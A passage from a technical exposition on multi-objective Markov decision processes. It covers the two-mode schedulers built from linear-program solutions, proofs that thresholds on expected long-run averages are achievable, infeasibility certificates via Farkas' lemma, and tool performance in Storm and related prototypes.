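where s' ranges over the reachable states. If we set N(s') = x(s') + y(s'), the denominator cancels and the transient equation remains. (The transient equation also allows for flow from U, but none leaves U.) So x(s) + y(s) solves the equations for N(s).

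It is also the only solution. The difference between two solutions satisfies the same equations without μ, so it stays the same if we follow the first mode for any number of steps. But from every reachable state, the probability of still being in the first mode after n steps goes to zero as n grows, so the difference must be zero.

So N(s) = x(s) + y(s). On each arrival in s, the scheduler switches with probability x(s)/(x(s) + y(s)), so the expected number of switches in s is x(s). Since it switches only once per run, x(s) is also the probability that it switches in s. By the same calculation, the first mode takes action a in s an average of y(s,a) times. So in reachable states, y has the meaning we gave it at the start.

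Etessami and colleagues prove the same identity between flows and expected visits for runs that should reach certain target states. Brázdil and colleagues apply this theorem by attaching an extra target to every state and treating a switch in state s as a move to its attached target.

**The second mode produces the frequencies x(s,a).** When the scheduler switches, the state is s with probability x(s). The balance equations make this distribution stationary for the second mode, so it stays the same at every later step. At each of these steps, the state is s and the scheduler takes action a with probability x(s) · x(s,a)/x(s) = x(s,a), and the expected reward is Σ r_i(s,a) · x(s,a).

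We still need to get from the expected reward per step to the expected long-run average. In the second mode, the run is a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. By the ergodic theorem, the average reward along a run of such a chain converges with probability 1. The limit can differ between runs, as in the one-way example, but because the rewards are bounded, its expected value equals the limit of the expected averages, which is Σ r_i(s,a) · x(s,a). The first mode doesn't change the limit because it lasts only finitely many steps. The threshold inequalities in the program ensure that the expected long-run average is at least v_i for every i.

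### When the flows match only by end component

In Brázdil and colleagues' version of the program, the settling probabilities w(s) match x only in total over each maximal end component, so a solution does not immediately give a scheduler.

An ordinary door connects the robot's two rooms, A and B, so both belong to the same maximal end component. The robot starts in A, earns the first reward by staying in A and the second by staying in B, and has thresholds (0.5, 0.5). One solution has a recurrent flow x of 1/2 on each "stay" action, w(A) = 1, w(B) = 0 and no transient flow. But a scheduler that settles in A at once and then follows x stays in A forever and earns (1, 0), which misses the second threshold.

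The state-by-state program excludes this solution because it requires the robot to settle in each room with probability 1/2. A transient flow of 1/2 must then go from A to B, so half of the runs move to B before they settle.

To prove that a suitable scheduler exists, Brázdil and colleagues let it visit the states of the component C in a fixed order s_1, s_2, and so on. Let x(C) be the total of x(s) over C. The scheduler settles in s_1 with probability x(s_1)/x(C). Otherwise it goes on to s_2 and settles there with probability x(s_2)/(x(C) − x(s_1)), and so on. This gives every state the right overall probability, but the scheduler needs memory to track its place in the order. By the theorem of Etessami and colleagues, a memoryless first mode can settle in each state with the same probabilities.

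To compute this first mode, Brázdil and colleagues solve a second system of linear constraints. They keep x from the first solution and divide the states where x is positive into the recurrent classes of the second mode. They then solve the transient equations again for new values of y and w, now also requiring the w(s) in each class to have the same sum as the x(s). In the two-room example, each room is its own class, so w(A) and w(B) must both be 1/2.

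Inside a single class, w and x may still differ, because the second mode visits the states of the class with the same long-run frequencies wherever it enters. This is why w(A) = 1 and w(B) = 0 caused no problem in the earlier example of two states that lead only to each other. The state-by-state program needs no second round because it already fixes, for each state, the probability of settling there.

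### The probability of switching on arrival

In the version with w, the correct probability of switching on arrival in s is w(s)/(w(s) + y(s)). The formula printed by Brázdil and colleagues omits the denominator. w(s) is the probability that the run ever settles in s, but the run may arrive there many times. The expected number of arrivals is w(s) + y(s), by the same argument as before, so dividing w(s) by this number gives the probability of switching on a single arrival. The two formulas agree if the expected number of arrivals is 1.

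The one-way example shows the difference if its loop in state 1 carries a transient flow of 1. The other values are still y(move) = 1/2 and w(1) = 1/2, so the expected number of arrivals in state 1 is 2. With the correct switching probability of 1/4, the scheduler settles with probability 1/4 on each arrival, stays for another round with probability 1/2, and moves with probability 1/4. It is therefore equally likely to settle in state 1 and to move, as required. With a switching probability of 1/2, these probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The scheduler is then three times as likely to settle as to move, so it earns (0.75, 0.25) and misses the second threshold. The existence proof does not depend on the formula, so the slip does not affect it.

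Baier and colleagues use the version with the denominator, and they face the same issue when a scheduler has to leave an end component through particular exits. In their example, a run enters at the first of two states and alternates between them until it leaves. It should leave from the first state with probability 1/3 and from the second with probability 2/3. To achieve this, the scheduler leaves with probability 1/6 on each visit to the first state and 2/5 on each visit to the second. In each round, the run then leaves from the first state with probability 1/6 and from the second with probability 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/3, which gives the required ratio of 1 to 2. The exit probabilities per visit are the target probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 divided by the expected numbers of visits, 2 and 5/3.

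### Removing randomness from the memory

The two-mode scheduler uses randomness both to choose actions and to change its mode, so an observer who sees only the states and actions cannot always tell which mode it is in. In what Brázdil and colleagues call a deterministic-update scheduler, the old memory, the last action and the new state determine each memory update, so the history determines the memory. Such schedulers may still choose actions at random, and they can meet the same thresholds with finite memory.

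The scheduler can use its random choice of action in place of a separate coin flip. In the one-way example, it picks "stay" or "move" with probability 1/2 each at the first step. If it picks "stay", it remembers this and stays forever. Two memory states are still enough here, but in general the scheduler needs more, because it has two things to decide in each maximal end component C.

One decision is whether to stay in C for good. Brázdil and colleagues reuse this part of their main proof, where the memory still changes at random. That randomness is easy to remove because leaving is a visible action. An exit is an action that is available in a state of C but does not belong to C. The scheduler visits the exits in a fixed order and at each one takes either the exit or an action inside C. If it takes none of the exits, it stays in C for good.

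Let y_out(C) be the total transient flow on the exits. On each arrival in C, the scheduler should take each exit e with overall probability y(e)/(x(C) + y_out(C)) and remain in C with probability x(C)/(x(C) + y_out(C)). If an exit leads back into C, that counts as a new arrival. The earlier proof, with each maximal end component treated as a single state, shows that the run remains in C with probability x(C).

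The other decision is where in C to settle. For this, Brázdil and colleagues pick a state c that has two actions, a and b, inside C. They number the states of C from s_1 to s_k and let the scheduler consider them in order. To decide about s_i, it goes to c and takes a with probability

x(s_i)/(x(C) − x(s_1) − ... − x(s_{i−1})),

and b otherwise. If it took a, it remembers the number i, goes to s_i and starts the second mode there. If it took b, it returns to c to decide about the next state. If no state has two actions inside C, there is nothing to decide, because every way of remaining in C gives the same long-run frequencies.

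The second decision alone needs up to 2k memory values, one for each state still under consideration and one for each state the scheduler may be heading to. If all 165 states of the disk drive and its queue form one end component, this means up to 330 values, compared with 2 for the scheduler whose memory can change at random.

### Computing the scheduler

Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming return a solution whose numbers have polynomially many digits. Computing the two-mode scheduler from it requires only additions and divisions, so the whole construction takes polynomial time. With three commands in every state, the drive's scheduler is a table of 165 switching probabilities and 990 action probabilities.

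Baier and colleagues timed their implementation on an ordinary desktop computer. For goals about reaching target states in a network protocol with 14,727 states, it took on average 12.8 seconds to build the linear program, less than 0.1 seconds to solve it and 0.6 seconds to compute the scheduler. For long-run averages, they solved the linear programs but did not compute schedulers. With a model of 9,440 states and 35,464 state-action pairs, it took 33 seconds to build the program and 0.6 seconds to solve it.

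Most solvers work with rounded numbers, and here small errors can have large effects. Suppose a solver returns x(move) = 10^−9 instead of 0 in the one-way example. Then the second mode leaves state 1 with probability about 2 · 10^−9 at each step. Every run eventually ends up in state 2, so the expected averages are (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Solvers commonly accept much larger errors, up to 10^−6 in each equation.

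Setting x to zero on all actions outside the maximal end components prevents this failure, but similar ones can happen inside a component. In the two-room example, suppose the recurrent flow should be zero on both crossings but comes out as 10^−9 from A to B and 2 · 10^−9 from B to A. The robot then spends two thirds of its time in A. Exact rational arithmetic avoids the problem. Otherwise, one can check the finished scheduler by computing the long-run averages of the finite Markov chain it produces.

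## From a scheduler to a solution

Every solution of the linear program gives a scheduler that meets the thresholds, and every scheduler that meets the thresholds gives a solution. So if the program has no solution, no scheduler can meet them, however much memory it uses.

This direction is harder because the scheduler is arbitrary. It may need infinite memory, and its frequencies may never converge. Some definitions exclude schedulers whose frequencies don't converge, such as the definition of the occupancy measure (the vector of long-run frequencies) in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026). A proof that no scheduler meets the thresholds must cover these schedulers too. It can use the frequencies over the first T steps, which are always well defined, and then let T grow.

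### Stopping at a random step

Fix any scheduler. Let p_t(s,a) be the probability that it takes action a in state s at step t, and let p_t(s) be the sum of these over a. Then p_1(s) = μ(s), and

p_{t+1}(s) = Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · p_t(s',a').

This equation holds even if the scheduler chooses its actions based on the whole history, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

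Now pick a step τ between 1 and T at random, with equal probabilities, and treat it as the step at which the run settles. Let x_T(s,a) be the probability that the scheduler takes a in s at step τ, and y_T(s,a) the expected number of times it does so before τ. Step t comes before τ with probability 1 − t/T, so

x_T(s,a) = (1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} p_t(s,a) and y_T(s,a) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 − t/T) · p_t(s,a).

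These numbers satisfy the transient equations exactly, for every T. By the equation for p_{t+1}, the transient flow into s is the sum of (1 − t/T) · p_{t+1}(s) over t from 1 to T. If we renumber the steps, this becomes the sum of (1 − (t−1)/T) · p_t(s) over t from 2 to T, since the last term has weight zero. Adding μ(s), which is p_1(s), supplies the missing term for t = 1. The left-hand side of the transient equation is therefore

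Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 − (t−1)/T) · p_t(s) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 − t/T) · p_t(s) + (1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} p_t(s),

and the two sums on the right are Σ_a y_T(s,a) and Σ_a x_T(s,a).

The balance equations hold only approximately. The recurrent flow into s minus the flow out of it is

(1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} (p_{t+1}(s) − p_t(s)) = (p_{T+1}(s) − p_1(s))/T,

because all the terms in between cancel. The error is at most 1/T.

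In the one-way example, the run starts in state 1 and can move to state 2 but not back. Suppose the scheduler moves at step t with probability 1/(t+1)². It needs infinite memory because it has to count the steps. The probability that it never moves is the infinite product of 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is exactly 1/2. Its long-run rewards are therefore (0.5, 0.5), the same as those of the scheduler that tosses a coin at the start.

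For T = 100, x_T(move) is about 0.005, although balance requires 0. The transient flow y_T(move) is about 0.47 and approaches 1/2 as T grows. But y_T(stay in 1) is about 26 and grows roughly like T/4.

### Letting T grow

Each x_T is a list of finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of the x_T converges to a limit x. This limit satisfies the balance equations because the error of 1/T tends to 0 as T grows.

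The transient flow is harder to handle, because the y_T(s,a) always add up to (T − 1)/2 and so cannot all converge. Some finite y still satisfies the transient equations together with x.

To see this, write the transient equations as

μ(s) − Σ_a x_T(s,a) = Σ_a y_T(s,a) − Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · y_T(s',a').

The right-hand side is the net transient flow out of s. Each unit of y(s,a) adds 1 to the net outflow of s and subtracts P(t|s,a) from that of every state t. We write d(s,a) for the vector of these changes, with one coordinate per state. The transient equations then require the vector with entries μ(s) − Σ_a x_T(s,a) to be a combination of the vectors d(s,a) with non-negative weights y_T(s,a). All such combinations form a cone, and we need to show that it is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

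If the arrows in a combination are linearly dependent, we can shift their weights along the dependence without changing the sum until one weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves only linearly independent arrows. In the example where A and B lead only to each other, y_100(A) is 25 and y_100(B) is 24.5. The two arrows cancel, so we can subtract 24.5 from both weights, which gives the earlier solution y(A) = 1/2 and y(B) = 0. In the one-way example, the arrow for staying in state 1 is zero, so we can drop its weight.

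There are only finitely many sets of linearly independent arrows, so infinitely many T in the subsequence use the same set. With the set fixed, the vector determines the weights, which vary continuously with it. Since the vectors converge, the weights for these T converge to finite, non-negative limits, which are the y we need.

### The thresholds

The sum of r_i(s,a) · x_T(s,a) is the expected average of reward r_i over the first T steps. Along the subsequence, it converges to the sum of r_i(s,a) · x(s,a). That limit cannot be less than the lower limit over all T. By Fatou's lemma, a standard result of probability theory, the lower limit of the expected averages is at least the expected lower limit, provided that the rewards are bounded below. A finite model has finitely many rewards, so they are. Therefore

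Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) · x(s,a) ≥ lim inf_{T→∞} E[average over T steps] ≥ E[lim inf_{T→∞} average over T steps] ≥ v_i.

The same subsequence works for all k rewards, because x_T does not depend on the rewards. This completes the proof.

A scheduler can yield more than one solution. When the on-off machine doubles the length of each block, the fraction of time it is on keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3. x(on) can be any number in that range, depending on the subsequence. The scheduler meets the thresholds (1/3, 1/3), and so do all of these solutions.

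A solution can also meet higher thresholds than the scheduler it comes from. For example, the scheduler that tosses a coin to choose between the doubling pattern and its mirror image earns only (1/3, 1/3). But x_T is 1/2 for both actions at every T, so the solution meets (1/2, 1/2).

### Two proofs by separation

Brázdil and colleagues choose the subsequence, check the balance equations and apply Fatou's lemma in the same way, but they obtain the transient flow differently. Almost every run eventually stays in one maximal end component. For each maximal end component C, let q(C) be the probability that a run eventually stays in C. The limit frequencies in C add up to q(C), so it is enough to find a scheduler under which a run eventually stays in each C with probability q(C).

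Suppose no scheduler settles with the probabilities q(C). The settling probabilities that schedulers can produce form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates the vector q from it. This gives weights w(C) for which the sum of w(C) · q(C) is larger than the same weighted sum for any scheduler that settles. Treat w(C) as the reward for each step in C. The original scheduler then earns the sum of w(C) · q(C) on average. With a single reward, some memoryless deterministic scheduler earns at least as much. If we follow this scheduler until it enters a recurrent class and then settle, the weighted sum is at least as large as the original scheduler's, which is a contradiction. The theorem of Etessami and colleagues then provides a memoryless first mode, and the expected number of times it takes each action gives the values of y.

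Kallenberg also uses a separating hyperplane, but applies it to the frequencies themselves. If a scheduler's limit frequencies lay outside the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the frequency vectors that memoryless deterministic schedulers produce, some reward would make that scheduler better than all the memoryless deterministic ones. This is again impossible, because some memoryless deterministic scheduler is optimal for any single reward. So the limit frequencies of every scheduler, whatever its memory, are a weighted average of those finitely many vectors.

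Kallenberg's example with starting probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16 has four memoryless deterministic schedulers. Under these schedulers, the process spends 7/16, 1, 3/16 and 1 of its time in state 2 in the long run, so schedulers in general can produce any share from 3/16 to 1. Kallenberg gets a share of 1/2 by mixing the first two schedulers with weights 8/9 and 1/9.

The random-step proof needs neither end components nor the theorem about single rewards. However, unlike Kallenberg's proof, it doesn't show that the extreme frequencies come from memoryless deterministic schedulers.

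### The shape of the achievable set

The two directions together show that a threshold vector is achievable exactly when the program has a solution. If we treat the thresholds v_1, ..., v_k as additional unknowns, the solutions (x, y, v) form a polyhedron, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities. Eliminating the variables in x and y one at a time leaves finitely many linear inequalities in v, so the achievable vectors also form a polyhedron. This polyhedron is closed downwards, because a scheduler that meets some thresholds also meets all lower ones.

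A polyhedron is convex, so every weighted average of two achievable vectors is achievable. A scheduler can also achieve the average by tossing a biased coin at the start to choose between the schedulers that achieve the two vectors.

For the robot that starts with a choice between going and holding, the possible averages of output and safety fill a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.4, 1) and (0.8, 0.2). The achievable set is the triangle and everything below or to the left of it. The thresholds (0.6, 0.6) lie halfway along the edge from (0.4, 1) to (0.8, 0.2), which is why the program had only one possible x. The vector (0.6, 0.7) lies outside the achievable set.

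The set of achievable vectors is closed, which follows from the polyhedron but not from the coin toss. This means that if schedulers can get arbitrarily close to a vector, some scheduler reaches it. In particular, schedulers can achieve all the optimal vectors, which are those where no component can rise unless another falls. Brázdil and colleagues point out that this is not automatic. If the achievable values were all the numbers below 2, the optimal value would be 2, and no scheduler would reach it.

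Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, use closedness to show that a best scheduler exists for a safety problem in which a controller should reach a goal with the highest possible probability while keeping the probability of ever entering a hazard below a limit. They assume that a run stays in the goal or the hazard once it enters. The probability of reaching the goal is then the long-run average of a reward of 1 per step in the goal, and the probability of avoiding the hazard is the long-run average of a reward of 1 per step outside the hazard. The possible frequencies form a closed and bounded set, so the linear program has a maximum whenever it is feasible, and the two-mode scheduler attains it.

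### Why two memory states are enough

Any scheduler that meets the thresholds, however complicated, gives a solution of the linear program, and that solution gives a scheduler with two memory states that meets the same thresholds. In the one-way example, the scheduler that counts steps gives the solution already found for that model, and this solution gives back the scheduler with the coin toss at the start.

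So infinite memory never helps with thresholds on expected long-run averages, but a memoryless scheduler can do far worse than one with finite memory. In an example of Omidi and colleagues, the controller can wait or try. Each try has no effect with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the goal or the hazard. Suppose the hazard accounts for 1% of the tries that have an effect, and the limit on its probability is 0.99%. As in the one-way example, a memoryless scheduler either always waits, and never reaches the goal, or is certain to leave the start state, and then ends in the hazard with probability 1%, which exceeds the limit. A scheduler that decides at the start to try forever with probability 0.99, and otherwise to wait forever, meets the limit exactly and reaches the goal with probability about 0.98.

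In a six-state example, the controller must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.85. The two-mode scheduler reaches the goal with probability 0.537. A memoryless scheduler built from its second mode reaches the goal with probability only 0.383. One built from its first mode reaches it with probability 0.591 but avoids the hazard with probability 0.8125, below the required 0.85.

### Upper limits break the equivalence

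The proof depends on using lower limits. With upper limits, the on-off machine could meet the thresholds (1, 1), although the program limits their total to 1. Blocks a hundred times as long as everything before them brought both upper limits to about 0.99. If the nth block is instead n times as long as everything before it, the machine has spent at least n/(n+1) of its time on the current action when that block ends, so both upper limits are exactly 1.

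The proof fails where it uses one subsequence for all rewards. x_T approaches (1, 0) at the ends of the on-phases and (0, 1) at the ends of the off-phases. Both limits satisfy the balance equations, but neither meets both thresholds. Fatou's lemma does not help, because the inequality is reversed for upper limits.

Only schedulers with infinite memory can exploit this difference, since the upper and lower limits agree with finite memory. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example with two states. Each state has a loop that gives 2 of a different reward, and moving between the states gives less than staying. A deterministic scheduler that stays longer on each successive visit can reach (2, 2) for upper limits, but only (1, 1) for lower limits.

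If the run itself must reach both values, the scheduler needs infinite memory even for (1, 1). With finite memory, it either keeps losing reward at a fixed rate by moving between the two states or eventually stays in one of them. If the thresholds apply only to expected values, it is enough to choose a state by coin toss at the start and stay there forever, which gives expected averages of (1, 1).

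The program can handle upper limits if each one has its own recurrent flow. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, do this for models in which every state can reach every other, with thresholds on the averages of individual runs. Each flow must satisfy the balance equations, add up to 1, and meet its own upper-limit threshold. It must also meet every lower-limit threshold, because those have to hold whichever flow the scheduler is following. The scheduler cycles through the flows, following them for longer and longer periods.

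For the on-off machine, suppose the fraction of time on must have a lower limit of at least 0.3 and an upper limit of at least 0.9, and the fraction of time off must have an upper limit of at least 0.7. The flows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) satisfy all the constraints. If the threshold for time off is 0.8 instead, the constraints can't be met, because the second flow would need at least 0.3 on and 0.8 off, and the two must sum to 1.

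### Infinitely many states

The proof also requires finitely many states and actions. A counter that goes from n to n + 1 at every step and earns 1 each time has an average reward of 1. But over the first T steps it spends only 1/T of its time in each state it visits, so x_T converges to zero in every state. The entries of the limit add up to 0 instead of 1, and the limit gives an average reward of 0.

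The argument for a finite transient flow can also fail, because a cone generated by infinitely many arrows need not be closed. For example, the arrows (1, 1), (1, 1/2), (1, 1/3) and so on converge to (1, 0), but no non-negative combination of them equals (1, 0).

There may then be no scheduler that achieves the optimal value. Suppose that in state n the scheduler can either continue to n + 1 and earn nothing, or stop and earn 1 − 1/n at every later step. By stopping late enough, it can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to 1, but it can never reach 1, and if it never stops it earns 0. Brázdil and colleagues note that an optimal scheduler can fail to exist even when the only goal is to reach a set of target states.

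Finite memory may not be enough either. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) studies models with countably many states, where the goal is to maximise the probability that the lower limit of the average reward is at least zero. In some cases memoryless deterministic schedulers are enough, but in others the scheduler must count its steps, track its total reward, or do both.

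Linear programming still works for some infinite models, but it needs extra assumptions and infinitely many unknowns. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Yu, 2022) covers a broad class of state spaces, including continuous ones. Its conditions include a restriction on the transition probabilities and a requirement that costs be strictly unbounded, which roughly means that they grow without limit as the run moves away from any bounded region. A run that drifts away like the counter would then have an infinite average cost. Under these conditions, Yu proves that the linear program has the same optimal value as its dual, a companion program that bounds its value.

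## When no scheduler exists: weights, certificates and the trade-off curve

Whenever a linear program has no solution, a short list of numbers proves it, and the user can check the list using only arithmetic. This matters because solvers have bugs, and a solver that prints only "infeasible" gives its user nothing to check.

### Farkas' lemma

The server that must finish 6 jobs a second on 1 watt shows the idea. Its constraints are 10x ≥ 6 and −2x ≥ −1. Adding five times the second to the first gives 0 ≥ 1, so no x satisfies both. By Farkas' lemma, which the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902, every infeasible system of linear inequalities has a refutation of this kind. For a matrix A and a vector c, exactly one of these statements is true:

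- some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ c;
- some u ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀu ≥ 0 and c·u < 0.

The entries of u are the multipliers. For the server, the constraints are −10x ≤ −6 and 2x ≤ 1. Then u = (1, 5) gives Aᵀu = −10 + 10 = 0 and c·u = −6 + 5 = −1.

The two statements cannot both hold, because together they would give 0 ≤ (Aᵀu)·x = u·(Ax) ≤ u·c < 0. One of them always holds, because the vectors that are at least Ax for some x ≥ 0 form a closed cone. If c lies in this cone, then Ax ≤ c for some x ≥ 0. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates c from the cone, and its coefficients are the multipliers u.

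An equation counts as two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier can have either sign.

### The certificate

To apply the lemma to the scheduler problem, multiply the transient equation for each state s by a number g(s), the balance equation by a number b(s), and the threshold for reward i by a weight z_i ≥ 0. For any solution (x, y), the two sets of equations add up to

Σ_s μ(s) · g(s) = Σ_{s,a} y(s,a) · [g(s) − Σ_t P(t|s,a) · g(t)] + Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · [g(s) + b(s) − Σ_t P(t|s,a) · b(t)].

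Suppose that for every state s and action a

- g(s) ≥ Σ_t P(t|s,a) · g(t) (the gain inequality), and
- g(s) + b(s) ≥ Σ_i z_i · r_i(s,a) + Σ_t P(t|s,a) · b(t) (the reward inequality).

Then the right-hand side is at least the weighted sum of the long-run averages, which is at least Σ_i z_i · v_i if x meets the thresholds. So the program is infeasible if

Σ_s μ(s) · g(s) < Σ_i z_i · v_i.

Numbers z, g and b with these three properties are an infeasibility certificate. By Farkas' lemma, one exists whenever the program is infeasible. The weights cannot all be zero, because then the equations would have no solution even without the thresholds, but every scheduler gives a solution. We can therefore divide all the numbers by the sum of the weights, so that the weights add up to 1. Baier and colleagues derive their certificates for long-run averages in the same way, but state them for costs, with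 the signs reversed.

A certificate also rules out every scheduler directly, without the linear program. Take any scheduler, and let G_t and B_t be the expected values of g and b at the state in step t, and R_t the expected weighted reward in that step. The gain inequality gives G_{t+1} ≤ G_t, so G_t never exceeds G_1 = Σ_s μ(s) · g(s). The reward inequality gives R_t ≤ G_t + B_t − B_{t+1}. When we add this up over the first T steps, all but two of the B terms cancel, and dividing by T gives

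(1/T) · (R_1 + ... + R_T) ≤ Σ_s μ(s) · g(s) + (B_1 − B_{T+1})/T.

The last term goes to zero because b takes only finitely many values. But if a scheduler met every threshold, then by Fatou's lemma the lower limit of the left-hand side would be at least Σ_i z_i · v_i, which contradicts the third property. The argument holds for schedulers with any amount of memory and randomness.

### The robot again

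The robot that chooses between going and holding cannot meet both thresholds, 0.6 for output and 0.7 for safety. A certificate proving this has weights z = (2/3, 1/3). Its g is 0.6 at start, 2/3 at site and 1/3 at base, and its b is zero everywhere.

| State | Action | Weighted reward | Gain inequality | Reward inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | go | 0 | 0.6 ≥ 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1/3 = 0.6 | 0.6 ≥ 0 |
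| start | hold | 0 | 0.6 ≥ 1/3 | 0.6 ≥ 0 |
| site | fast | 2/3 | 2/3 ≥ 2/3 | 2/3 ≥ 2/3 |
| site | careful | 2/3 | 2/3 ≥ 2/3 | 2/3 ≥ 2/3 |
| base | idle | 1/3 | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |

The run begins at start, where g is 0.6. The thresholds require a weighted average of 2/3 · 0.6 + 1/3 · 0.7, or about 0.633, so no scheduler can meet them.

These weights count output twice as much as safety. The robot then earns the same weighted reward at site whether it is fast or careful, so reaching site is worth 2/3 per step. The same numbers rule out every threshold vector with 2v_1 + v_2 > 1.8. The boundary of that region is the line through (0.4, 1) and (0.8, 0.2), which contains an edge of the achievable set.

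The achievable vector (0.6, 0.6) lies on this line. Its weighted threshold is 0.6, the same as g at start, so the numbers do not rule it out, but they do prove that no scheduler exceeds both thresholds at once. For strict thresholds, Baier and colleagues use this kind of certificate with ≤ instead of < in the last condition.

### Gain and bias

Fixing the weights combines the rewards into a single weighted reward. The smallest g that satisfies the inequalities with some b is the gain, the best long-run average of this reward from each state. For the robot, the gain is 2/3 at site and 1/3 at base. A certificate may use larger values of g, as long as the average at the start stays below the weighted threshold.

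The bias b accounts for temporary advantages and disadvantages. The robot does not need it, but the simplified disk drive does. In that model the drive cannot keep its average power within 1 watt while spending at most 5% of its steps starting up. To prove this, charge 1 for each watt and 18 for each start-up step. (Dividing by 19 would make the weights add up to 1.)

A step with the drive on then counts as 2, a step with it off as 0, and a start-up step as 4 + 18 = 22. Once the drive is off, it stays off for 10 steps on average. Compared with leaving it on, this lowers the total by 20, and the start-up step that follows raises it by 20. Switching off therefore doesn't change the long-run average, which is 2 per step whatever the controller does. The two limits allow only 1 + 18 · 0.05 = 1.9 per step, so no scheduler can meet both.

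Because the rewards are negative costs, the certificate has g = −2 in every state. The bias b is 20 when the drive is on or off and 0 when it is about to start up, because starting up incurs an immediate extra cost of 20. At the off state, for example, the reward inequality is −2 + 20 ≥ 0 + 0.9 · 20 + 0.1 · 0, and both sides equal 18. If b were 0 everywhere, this inequality would require g ≥ 0 at the off state, and the proof would fail.

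### One program for both answers

A small change to the linear program makes it return either a scheduler or a certificate. Add an unknown ε, require each long-run average to be at least v_i + ε, and maximise ε. The maximum is the margin by which a scheduler can exceed all the thresholds, or, if it is negative, the shortfall. By the duality theorem of linear programming, it equals the smallest possible value of

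Σ_s μ(s) · g(s) − Σ_i z_i · v_i

over all z, g and b that satisfy the gain and reward inequalities, with weights that add up to 1. If the margin is at least zero, the solution gives a scheduler. If it is negative, the optimal z, g and b are a certificate, and standard solvers return these dual values together with the solution.

For the robot with thresholds (0.6, 0.7), the margin is 0.6 − 0.6333..., or −1/30. Lowering both thresholds by 1/30 makes them achievable. Knowing this is more useful to a designer than knowing only that the original thresholds can't be met.

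A certificate consists of k weights and two numbers per state. For the drive with 165 states, three commands in every state and two thresholds, this is 332 numbers, which a checker inserts into 990 inequalities and one comparison at the start. A solution (x, y) is just as easy to check, so it is a certificate for the answer yes. Baier and colleagues point out that checking a scheduler takes more work, because the checker must first compute the long-run behaviour of the resulting Markov chain.

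### What certificates cost in practice

Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used PRISM and Storm, are programs that check whether a model meets a requirement. Baier and colleagues cite bugs found in such tools as a reason to want certificates. Their Python prototype reads models through Storm and solves the linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

The tests for long-run averages used three families of models: clients that share a server, the dining philosophers (processes that compete for shared resources), and sensors that communicate over an unreliable channel. The table covers the largest model in each family. "Yes" means finding flows that prove a scheduler meets all the bounds, and "no" means finding a certificate that no scheduler keeps every average below its bound. Times are in seconds and exclude building the model and the linear program.

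| Model | States | Rewards | Prototype, yes | Prototype, no | Storm, yes | Storm, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and server | 4,864 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Philosophers | 9,440 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sensors | 7,860 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Storm was faster in all but one case, but it returned no certificates. Again, building the programs took longer than solving them, though it took only 5 to 6 seconds when the answer was "no". A faster implementation could reduce the building time. Since the user does not know the answer in advance, the prototype may have to try both programs. Baier and colleagues found that showing one program has no solution took about as long as solving the other, so certification roughly doubles the solving time.

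A certificate can also show which part of the model makes the thresholds impossible to meet. Suppose the robot's output threshold is 0.9. With all the weight on output, g is 0.8 at start, 1 at site and 0 at base. The value at site is already the highest possible, so we could replace site with a state that earns the maximum of every reward, and the proof would still work. The robot can't meet the thresholds because it reaches site with probability at most 0.8, whatever it could earn there. The states start and base form a witnessing subsystem, Baier and colleagues' term for a part of the model that is enough to prove the answer.

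A mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state can find the smallest such part. Solving it is much harder than finding a certificate, and on the larger models the solver often reached its five-minute limit. When the answer was yes, the parts it found contained between 0.8% and 7.6% of the states in the long-run average models. When the answer was no, they contained at least 89% of the states, and all of them in the dining philosophers. More computing time would not have made these parts much smaller, because the solver finished on the smaller models and proved that the smallest part has at least 91% of the states.

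The difference makes sense because a proof of impossibility has to cover every route a scheduler could take. But the result depends on the model. In a protocol that assigns network addresses, with goals about reaching certain states, 29 of 12,881 states were enough to prove a statement about all schedulers.

### Searching over weights

Storm does not pass the whole linear program to a solver. It searches for suitable weights and solves a problem with a single reward for each choice. Vojtěch Forejt, Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker published this method in 2012 for goals such as reaching target states, and Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen extended it to long-run averages in 2021. It keeps a list of vectors that schedulers are known to earn and repeats these steps:

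1. Choose weights z for which the weighted threshold z·v is higher than z·p for every vector p on the list.
2. Find a scheduler that maximises the long-run average of the weighted reward. Call the maximum γ.
3. If γ < z·v, stop. No scheduler meets the thresholds.
4. Otherwise, compute the long-run averages this scheduler earns for the individual rewards and add them to the list.
5. If some weighted average of the vectors on the list meets all the thresholds, stop. A scheduler can meet them by choosing at random, at the start, between the schedulers found.

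For the robot with thresholds (0.6, 0.6), we start with equal weights. The best scheduler goes to site and is careful there, which earns (0.4, 1). The output of 0.4 is too low, so we next put all the weight on output. The best scheduler now goes to site and is fast, which earns (0.8, 0.2). The midpoint of the two vectors is (0.6, 0.6), so tossing a fair coin to choose between the two schedulers meets the thresholds.

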